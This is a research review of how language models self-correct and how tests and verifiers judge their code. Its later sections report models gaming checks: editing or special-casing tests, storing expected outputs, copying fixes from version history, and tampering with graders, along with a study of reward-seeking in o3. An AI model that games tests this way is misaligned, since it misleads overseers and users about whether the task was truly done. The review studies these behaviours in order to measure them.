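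### How training can produce empty second answers

A model can satisfy training meant to teach self-correction without learning to correct anything. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) worked out why in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their 2024 experiments used models that are now old, but the problem comes from the reward and could affect newer models too.

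If training rewards a model when its second answer is right, the model can earn that reward by learning to find and fix its mistakes, or by improving its first answer and then repeating it. Both strategies score equally well on the training problems, so the reward doesn't favour correction.

Kumar and colleagues first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Before this training, reviewing its work lowered the model's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 52.6% to 41.4%. When the training examples also included right answers that stayed right, accuracy was 55.0% both before and after review. No answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong, because the model had practically stopped revising. Reinforcement learning on the second answer similarly improved both answers without widening the gap between them.

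Their method, SCoRe, trains in two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while penalising any drift in the first answers away from those of the original model. The model therefore can't succeed by improving the first answer and copying it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and α is 2, the bonus is 2 for correcting a wrong answer, −2 for making a right answer wrong, and 0 for leaving the score unchanged.

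After this training, Gemini's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 60.0% to 64.4% when it reviewed its answers. Its repair rate was 14.5%, compared with about 10% for the original model, and its damage rate was about 2%, compared with 30%, so most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. On HumanEval, by contrast, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved mostly by repairing more wrong programs. Its repair rate rose from 17% to 32%, while its damage rate fell only from 9% to 6%. Both parts of the method seem to matter, since the gain from review on the mathematics problems fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

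When α is above 1, the bonus gives a wrong answer followed by a right one more total reward than two right answers, so a model could in principle learn to give a wrong answer first. There is little sign that this happened. First-answer accuracy rose by 7 points on the mathematics problems and fell by only about 1 point on HumanEval.

### Judging patches without running them

In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (March 2026), Ugare and Chandra tested judgement separately from repair. They gave a model two patches for the same bug and asked it to decide whether both would give the same result on every test in the project. The model could search the repository and read the tests, but it couldn't run the project's code.

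One pair of patches came from Django, a Python web framework, which printed two-digit years incorrectly for dates before the year 1000. The first patch called `format(year, "04d")` and kept the last two characters. The second took the remainder after dividing the year by 100 and printed it with two digits. For the year 476 both appear to give "76", and a model reasoning freely concluded that the patches were equivalent. But the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date and crashes when given a number, so the first patch fails every time even though it looks like a genuine correction.

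To catch such cases, Ugare and Chandra gave the model a form to fill in. For each patch, the model had to write down what changed, trace the code for each test, and say whether the test would pass. If it judged the patches different, it had to name a test that showed the difference. In the Django case, the model followed the call to `format` and found the local definition. DeskCheck, the repository agent that traces code in its written reasoning, uses much the same method.

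The first experiment used 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, including patches that looked alike but behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 78.2% correctly with free reasoning and 88.8% with the form, which took almost three times as many steps. The published percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. The form mostly prevented false alarms. It raised the number of equivalent pairs the model recognised from 78 to 93, but the number of differing pairs it caught only from 55 to 58. Used as a verifier, the model would still have wrongly passed 12 of the 70 differing pairs, even with the form.

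The second experiment compared 200 patches written by a coding agent with the developers' own fixes. Half of the agent's patches were correct. The table gives the percentage that each model judged correctly.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, patches and bug report only | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| One call, with the changed files | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Exploring the repository, free reasoning | 84.5 | 87.0 |
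| Exploring the repository, with the form | 91.5 | 93.0 |

For comparison, a measure of text similarity between the two patches reached 73%, and only with a cut-off chosen on the same data. Access to the repository made little difference to Opus until the form required it to trace the code.

The 93% figure depends on information that a model fixing a new bug wouldn't have. The judge was given the developers' solution, which makes this close to answer-key feedback, and it could also read the tests. Because those tests defined success, a patch written only to pass them would count as equivalent to a real fix.

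Opus's remaining errors had three main causes. Sometimes it assumed what a function did instead of following the code as instructed. When a patch used an outside library whose source wasn't available, it guessed the behaviour from the function's name. In other cases it noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

### Recovered scores and partial repairs

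A program can also produce the right result while its faults remain. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, November 2026) studied this in machine-learning projects, where success means reaching a target score. One AI agent put bugs into 22 working projects, and other models tried to remove them. To find out which inserted changes did harm, the researchers applied each one alone to the clean project and measured the score.

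In the initial pool, 97 of 364 changes had no material effect on the test score. The researchers call nearly all of these decoys, although the agent had meant them to break the code. The agent had to make a minimum number of changes, which may have encouraged padding, but a failure rate of more than a quarter suggests that it couldn't reliably predict which edits would matter. The researchers removed almost all the decoys before testing, so the benchmark does not measure how often models mistake a harmless edit for a fault.

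It does show that a model can recover a project's score without removing every bug. With one bug per project, Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 95% of the projects. With ten, it recovered the original score in 64% but removed every bug in only 14%. In the 50% where the score recovered but bugs remained, either improvements elsewhere made up for those bugs or the bugs had too little effect to hold the score down. A model that aims only to recover the score has no reason to look for these remaining bugs.

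The 14% also understates how much the edits fixed. Opus fixed 81% of the individual bugs in this group, and if each bug had an independent 81% chance of being fixed, Opus would fix all ten only 12% of the time. The counts also depend on the accuracy of another model, which could see the original code and judged whether each bug was gone.

Every model had more trouble with bugs that left the visible score unchanged. In one project, the inserted code added random noise to the final predictions but not to the validation results the agent saw, so the validation score was accurate but didn't reveal the bug. The small model Qwen3.5-9B noticed that its validation score was 0.804 instead of the expected 0.809, adjusted an unrelated text setting, and finished without opening the file that contained the bug.

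Ordinary test suites have the same weakness. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 real bugs from Java projects and inspected 812 of the resulting patches by hand. They found 73% faulty. In almost half of the faulty patches, the model had changed code that didn't cause the bug, and in another 18% it had found the right place but taken the wrong approach.

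Partial repairs, in which the model made only some of the necessary changes, were less common, at 52 of the 812 patches. In one, the developer had corrected the handling of missing values on two code paths, and Claude corrected only one. This is the same kind of error as fixing only one return in `clamp`.

Passing the tests did not prove that a patch was a genuine correction. About 16% of the faulty patches had passed every test, so roughly 30% of all passing patches were wrong. That estimate may be somewhat too high, because Cai and colleagues judged patches against the developer's own, and a different change can sometimes be acceptable. But the two annotators largely agreed on what was wrong with the patches before they discussed them.

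### Dependence on the model, the prompt and a failing test

When Stoica and colleagues turned off GPT-5.1's reasoning, the share of problems it solved with the minimal-fix prompt fell from 89% to 53%. Its edits were still about the same size, with a relative similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.90. Measuring only the size of the edits would barely have revealed that the fixes had become much worse.

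The benefit of a structured prompt depends on the model and the task. The prompt that improved both Claude models' judgement of patches helped Sonnet less on other tasks. When Ugare and Chandra used similar prompts for questions about code, Opus's score rose from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet's rose only from 84.2% to 84.8%. At locating a bug from a failing test, Opus improved by about 5 points and Sonnet got slightly worse. A structured prompt can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one case the model carefully traced five functions but missed the later code that already handled the problem, and it gave a confident wrong answer.

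A failing test helps even if the model can read it but cannot run it. Cai and colleagues first showed the models only the faulty functions, then repeated the task with the text of the failing tests and an extra exercise. The table gives the percentage of 832 bugs for which the patch passed the developers' tests.

| Model | Faulty functions only | With failing tests, then write more tests | With failing tests, after predicting which lines run |
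|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.0 | 37.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 26.3 | 46.5 | 55.9 |

The tests probably helped because they showed what the code was supposed to do, which the functions alone often left unclear. Both exercises came with the same tests, but the models predicted which lines would run before they wrote their patch, while the extra tests came after it. That order may be why the prediction exercise gave DeepSeek and GPT-5 another 9 to 11 points, though it added less than 2 for Claude.

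In another comparison from the same experiments, Claude fixed more bugs without seeing a failing test than with one, but this may be because it had more attempts without one. Some projects had so many tests that the researchers split them across several prompts, only some of which included a failing test. Of 404 bugs whose tests were split this way, Claude fixed 17 only when it saw a failing test and 50 only when it did not, whereas GPT-5 fixed 59 and 36. A bug counted as fixed if any of its prompts led to a passing patch, and most prompts for a long list of tests would lack the few that failed.

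## Passing the tests without doing the task

A loop that stops at the first answer to pass the tests can stop at a wrong answer, as coding agents often did when their own checks accepted faulty patches. The reliability of a pass depends on how many wrong answers the tests accept and how often the model gets the task right.

### What a pass is worth

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, and let f be the false-pass rate, the share of its wrong answers that the tests accept. Suppose that right answers always pass. Of all the answers, a share p are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

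p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong answers. If the model gets a task right 10% of the time, 1,000 answers include 100 right ones and 900 wrong ones, 45 of which pass, so about 69% of the accepted answers are right. On a harder task, where the model is right 1% of the time, 1,000 answers include 10 right ones and about 50 wrong ones that pass, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. The share falls because the harder task produces 99 wrong answers for each right one, compared with 9 on the easier task. To bring it back to 69%, the tests would have to accept fewer than 0.5% of wrong answers.

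More attempts raise the chance that some answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending with a right answer after up to N attempts. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single attempt passes, the result is

(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

On the harder task, 50 attempts checked by the imperfect tests end with a right answer 16% of the time and with a false pass 79% of the time. With a sound verifier, 50 attempts would end with a right answer about 40% of the time and never with a wrong one. With unlimited attempts, the rate of right answers would rise to 100% with the sound verifier but only to 17% with the imperfect tests.

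Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling with real tests. They had models retry HumanEval problems until a program passed the original tests, then checked that program against the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+. Many weaker models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however often they tried, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. False passes also became more common with more attempts, because the easy problems were soon solved and the hard ones remained. When a false pass was penalized four times as much as a right answer was rewarded, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that analysis.

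The false-pass rate depends on the model as well as the tests. On HumanEval, Iyengar measured rates from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A pass from the stronger model can still be more reliable. If the weaker model were right 10% of the time and the stronger one 90%, then 88% of the weaker model's passing answers would be correct, compared with 97% of the stronger model's.

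Tests can also reject right answers. OpenAI warns in *Separating signal from noise* that tests taken from real code changes can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. If the tests in the first example also rejected a fifth of the right answers, the share of accepted answers that were right would fall from 69% to 64%. The effect may be worse on hard tasks. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) required programs to pass up to four model-written tests before using them as training data, and each added test removed a disproportionate number of hard problems.

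Extra checks lower the false-pass rate only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Using the majority vote of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change improved the results.

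### Overfitting and evasion

A model can produce a false pass unintentionally, through honest overfitting. If the tests are its main guide to what the code should do, it may write code that handles the tested cases and little else. In deliberate evasion, the model makes the tests pass despite evidence that its code doesn't do the task. Both give the same test result, so telling them apart requires looking at the code or the record of the model's work.

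*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building 30 whole programs, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification required to work together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones.

One database program used separate code for each kind of query, and the parts did not share the information needed to run a combined query. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores reward hacking, but they acknowledge that this failure was not deliberate and found that deliberate exploits were rare. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. On ordinary programming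 problems, it counts a program as cheating only if a monitoring model finds values copied from the visible tests or fixed answers written to pass them.

A search guided by tests can favor an exploit over a real attempt at the task. In one of the rare exploits, an agent asked to write a C compiler wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it wrote a version that just stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The program controlling the search kept it because it had the higher visible score.

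### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures evasion directly by changing the tests of existing tasks so that no program can both follow the written instructions and pass. In one task, a function had to count certain numbers in a range. The correct count for one input was 2, but the altered test expected 3. A second version of each task kept the original check and added another that contradicted it. A model can therefore pass these tasks only by violating the instructions.

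Each version contained 103 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repository bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The standard prompt told the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks whose tests had one altered value. On the repository tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the competition problems with one altered value, but it had no tools for editing files there, so the type of task may not explain the difference. The models passed by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, or interfering with how the tests compared values. On the contradictory repository tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of these methods.

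The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often models passed contradictory tests on competition problems. GPT-5 and o3 both passed the tests on more than 85% of these problems under the two loosest prompts, one of which asked the model to pass all the tests. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 passed on 1% and o3 on 33%. Wording mattered less on the repository tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

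Letting the models end the task by asking for human help worked better there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. Some of the cheating probably happened because the setup repeatedly prompted the models to retry a task that had no honest solution.

Test feedback makes repair possible, but it also made models more likely to pass tests without doing the task. Allowing several submissions, with a report on the failed tests after each, raised the models' average success rate on the unaltered repository tasks from 80% to 83% and their pass rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

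Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests from the models, which cut passes on impossible tasks to nearly zero but lowered success on the ordinary versions. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored the ordinary success rate. This restriction worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it could not stop a model from writing code specifically for the tested inputs.

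The exact rates are less certain than the direction of these effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of 348 repository tasks with one altered value and 66 of 348 with contradictory tests, because the altered test files were broken, and some did not compile. A pass also doesn't always prove intent. In one task, Opus 4.1 kept giving priority to an outdated setting, as the altered test required, and described this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse.

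### Newer models

Later models differ widely, even within one family. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the altered competition problems, this time with tools. Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of 90 problems with one altered value, Opus 5.5 passed 6% of the same 90, and Haiku 5.5 passed 3% of 60. None passed a problem with contradictory tests. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 passes examined, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

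Adding one sentence to the prompt again made a large difference. On 60 of the problems with an altered value, Sonnet passed 22 without the added sentence, 8 with a sentence stating that an AI reviewer would read the record, and 1 with an instruction not to write special cases for tests. Its success on the original problems did not change.

In Ghosh's records, the model wrote the special case before running any test in 16 of the 55 passes, and repeated failures did not predict which attempts would end in a special case. These results give little support, at least for these models, to Zhong and colleagues' suggestion that models turn to shortcuts after honest attempts fail.

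Ordinary benchmarks have honest solutions, so researchers have to judge whether each pass was earned. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had model judges examine the records of passing attempts. They counted a pass as a deliberate violation only if the record showed a specific way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and a link to the score. They classed other unearned passes as weaknesses in the verifier. The table gives their results for SWE-bench Pro.

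| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a deliberate violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

Models often committed violations by finding the real fix in the repository's version history. Differences in which tasks the models passed don't fully explain the fall in violations among the newest models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation on 67%. But Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the version history or the internet, so some of the rise and fall may reflect the setup.

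### Learning what the grader wants

Training can increase a model's dependence on the tests, because reinforcement learning rewards a false pass as much as a real one. Khalifa and colleagues studied this with arithmetic puzzles in which a model could find a solution or tamper with the files that checked it. They first trained small models on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, keeping every example that passed the tests, including the roughly 1.2% that had passed by tampering.

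Reinforcement learning then amplified the tampering in some models. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to tamper when Khalifa and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning alone, but when it was given the examples first, it tampered in 96% of its final answers. Llama 3.1 8B's tampering rate stayed near zero even with the examples.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for a more general effect in OpenAI's o3. A model that aims to do the task behaves the same as one that aims for a good grade, as long as the grader rewards doing the task. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies of the same version on invented articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the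 reverse.

Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With a version from late in o3's reinforcement learning, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

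A second experiment used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers compared how often the two copies used a style, with the measure

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

Here R₁ is the rate when the grader supposedly prefers the style and the other party doesn't, and R₂ is the rate when the preferences are reversed. Rates of 70% and 40% give a gap of about 1.25, and a positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader's supposed preference over the other party's. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap rose during training. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and leadership, so it is unlikely that the rise occurred only because later versions absorbed the documents better.

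These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The figures also come from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that something in the documents favoured one side. Still, if a model optimizes for the grader's approval, a weak test both lets wrong answers through and encourages the model to produce them.

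### What hidden tests catch

Hidden tests work well against code fitted to particular inputs, such as the compiler with stored outputs, and an agent cannot edit tests it cannot reach. They also reveal unintentional overfitting, because the final score comes from tests that the search did not use.

Hidden tests are much weaker against a copied solution. If an agent finds the real fix and copies it, its patch will pass every hidden test that the fix passes. Blocking one route to the answer may not be enough. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the solution in the version history but left a readable copy of the withheld test elsewhere, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts.

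Making more of the tests visible has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents visible tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task. Better tests seem to help when the agent could already do the work but didn't know it was necessary.

Hidden tests also check only behaviour that someone thought to test, while a project's maintainers care about the rest of the code too. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches, or pull requests (PRs). The patches covered 95 issues in three Python projects and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers did not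 know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Reviewers disagree about what counts as good code, so METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the benchmark, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

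The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the reported problem and others for breaking something else. They rejected many for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Those patches may have met the written specification, so the share that maintainers would reject is higher than the share of false passes. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models.

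METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.

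## Gains on simple and complex tasks

With a perfect verifier, one round of revision raises accuracy by (1 − a)r, where a is the accuracy of the first attempt and r is the fraction of errors the model repairs. The gain on a task can therefore be small because the model repairs few of its errors or because it made few. The three tasks in this table are invented to illustrate this.

| Invented task | Right at first (a) | Repair rate (r) | Gain in points |
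|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.5 |

The share of wrong answers that the model repairs is twelve times as high on the easy task as on the hard one, but the model gains less on the easy task because it had so few wrong answers to repair. The normalised gain, which equals r here, falls steadily as the tasks get harder.

Raw gain can peak in the middle even when the feedback is useless. If a model solves a problem with probability p, one independent retry gains p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. With n tries in total, the gain over the first is

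(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten tries, the gain peaks at a p of about 0.23, where accuracy rises by 70 points. Models that start near that level on a benchmark can therefore make large gains whatever the feedback contains.

The satisfiability problems that Stav and colleagues used nearly match the conditions in the first calculation, because the models rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one when reviewing their work.

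| Model | First answer (%) | Gain in points | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 30.3 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.2 | 58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 18.0 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 3.0 | 100 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gain and corrected every mistake, though it made only seven.

Gemini 2.5 Flash gained more points from self-repair on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, but it repaired only 16% of its failures on LiveCodeBench, compared with 73% on HumanEval. This weakens Arimbur's suggestion that self-repair may scale to harder benchmarks, which was based on larger relative gains on LiveCodeBench.

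### Whether gains peak in the middle

The cleanest test varies the difficulty of a single task. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points, and made it harder by adding points. GPT-4o had up to 256 independent tries with a perfect verifier, or up to 32 tries with comments from a critic that had access to the correct answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on the easy problems but did not improve significantly on the hard ones.

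In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge answers to mathematics, knowledge and logic questions, and kept only the answers that a judge accepted. This filtering helped little on the easiest and hardest problems. As problems got harder, the judges recognised fewer of the right answers, while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. These results are consistent with gains being largest on problems of medium difficulty, although the models only filtered answers and did not revise them.

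Results for newer models on harder benchmarks are less consistent. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they learned whether each submission was right, or its score on the medical benchmark HealthBench. In the other they received only an acknowledgement, and a run counted as solved if any submission was right. The first-submission scores below are approximations calculated from the published gains.

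| Benchmark | First submission (%) | Gain with a verdict | Gain without | Failures recovered with a verdict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 24 | 25.2 | 9.3 | 33 |
| HealthBench | 35 | 15.7 | 12.7 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53 | 16.0 | 12.7 | 34 |
| TerminalBench | 53 | 12.4 | 8.4 | 27 |
| FrontierMath | 57 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 18 |

The largest gain came on the benchmark with the lowest starting score. This is consistent with the calculation, since repeated tries move the curve's peak towards harder problems, and the models kept improving on Humanity's Last Exam for 12 or 13 submissions. But the five benchmarks differ in much more than difficulty, and none starts near 10% or 95%, so the results aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems.

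The verdict significantly raised eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the runs without a verdict ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. A verdict of "wrong" gave no information about the mistake, so it probably helped mainly by keeping the model searching.

### Four meanings of complexity

Researchers call a task complex when models usually fail it at first, when it takes many steps or spans many files, or when the errors are in logic rather than form. These properties often occur together, but they don't necessarily have the same effect on how much feedback helps.

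Low first-try accuracy doesn't show why a model fails. A model may lack a fact, misread the question or run out of space, and a retry helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

Each new attempt at a task with many steps uses a lot of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten runs did better once the total passed about 219,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, where a model works through a task by typing commands, they began to do better somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. Extra steps don't necessarily make feedback less useful, since hints improved Llama 4 Scout's results more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit.

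*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports very little gain on one task with many steps. The system has a language model write small Python checks, then searches for the set of one to six checks that best predicts which answers are right. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave the best sets to GPT-4.1 as tools and asked it to check a draft before answering.

| Benchmark | Without checks (%) | With checks (%) | Gain in points |
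|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 34.7 | 51.7 | 17.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 43.3 | 6.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (competition programming) | 39.0 | 42.9 | 3.9 |
| ComplexFuncBench (chains of tool calls) | 61.7 | 63.3 | 1.6 |

ComplexFuncBench had the highest starting score, so complexity here cannot mean low first-try accuracy. The high starting score doesn't explain the small gain, because the checks also removed a smaller share of its errors, 4% compared with 26% on IFBench. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think that feedback about an instruction is more direct and easier to act on, while ComplexFuncBench already gives the model many tools to manage. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

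Poor checks are unlikely to explain why the gain on ComplexFuncBench was only 1.6 points. The best set of checks for that benchmark had an F1 score, which measures how well the checks predicted success, of 96.4 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for IFBench. However, the search selected the checks using GPT-4.1's own answers, and the ComplexFuncBench score fell to 74.3 on another model's answers. A gain of 1.6 points is also small enough to come from one extra success in 60. GPT-4.1 was not tested on reviewing a draft without the checks, so some of the gain on each benchmark may come from the review itself.

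A fault is harder to locate among many files, because a test may fail in one place when the cause is in another. Still, the models recovered about as large a share of their failures on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses whole repositories, as on the short questions of Humanity's Last Exam. DeskCheck's gains from tracing code by reasoning were also on SWE-Bench Pro. None of these experiments varied only the number of files, so its effect is unknown.

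Even on simple tasks, some kinds of error are harder for models to repair than others. In short Python programs, models repaired undefined names more often than wrong results, and the same was true of Lean proofs. The errors a strong model still makes on an easy benchmark can therefore be mostly ones that are hard to repair.

### Stronger models and deeper errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* hypothesizes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading a problem, while weak models make more arithmetic mistakes that rechecking will catch. In the experiment, each model attempted 500 of the more complicated GSM8K problems and then rechecked only the answers it had got wrong.

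| Model | Right at first (%) | Errors | Corrected in one pass (%) | With its own hint (%) | In up to three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 29.1 | 12.8 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 26.8 | 15.5 | 67.9 |

The paper calls the single-pass result an accuracy-correction paradox, because DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five of them (16.7%), so the 95% range runs from 6% to 35% and overlaps the ranges for both other models. The order of correction rates also reverses in the hint condition, where each model first guessed which step was wrong. The abstract says that these hints hurt every model, yet DeepSeek corrected eight errors with them and five without.

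The three-round result is much stronger evidence of a difference, since the ranges are far apart. But it doesn't show that the errors were deeper, because faulty answer keys would have a similar effect. If 1% of the 500 keys were wrong, each model would have five errors it couldn't correct. Those five would be a sixth of DeepSeek's errors but only 3% of GPT-3.5's.

The evidence about error types is weaker still. Each model classified its own mistakes, and the paper reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. The figures can't cover all 30 of DeepSeek's errors, because no whole number of errors out of 30 rounds to the 44% reported for misreadings. All three models' percentages would fit samples of only eight or nine errors.

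Other work supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, that strong models' mistakes are harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues found that judges missed more of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models find wrong steps in difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest to catch and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were the hardest.

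Stronger models sometimes correct a larger share of their errors than weaker ones. On Stav and colleagues' satisfiability problems, the share corrected mostly rose with first-try accuracy. When models had test output, Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired more than twice as large a share of its HumanEval failures as Llama 3.1 8B. A strong model can check its work against a satisfiability formula or a failing test, but a misread word problem gives it nothing definite to check against.

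### Correction methods across seven datasets

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* concludes that correction helps most on complex reasoning tasks. It compares 11 correction methods on its benchmark, CorrectBench, which has about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. The table shows average results for two of the methods, CoVe and RARR. In CoVe, the model writes questions that test its own answer and then answers them. RARR searches for outside evidence and revises the answer to fit. The columns for net errors removed give the normalised gain.

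| Dataset | First answer (%) | CoVe gain | Net errors removed (%) | RARR gain | Net errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23 | 18.3 | 22 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 61.2 | 9.9 | 26 | 5.6 | 14 |
| HumanEval | 72.7 | 4.3 | 16 | 4.6 | 17 |
| MATH | 75.1 | 4.2 | 17 | 7.7 | 31 |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0 | −1.4 | −7 | 0.6 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | 80.8 | 2.3 | 12 | 4.7 | 24 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 5.8 | 43 | 2.5 | 18 |

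GPQA stands out in raw gains. When gains are measured as a share of errors, however, CoVe did best on GSM8K, the easiest dataset, and RARR did best on MATH. On this measure, neither method's gains rise or fall steadily with difficulty.

The GPQA gains may also be inflated. Guessing among the four options should score about 25%, but the first answers averaged 18.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's scored only 7.5%. Unless CorrectBench removed the options, many first answers were probably unreadable or incomplete, and a second pass could raise the score by supplying a usable answer. CorrectBench had no condition that only repeated the question, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from usable answers replacing unusable ones.

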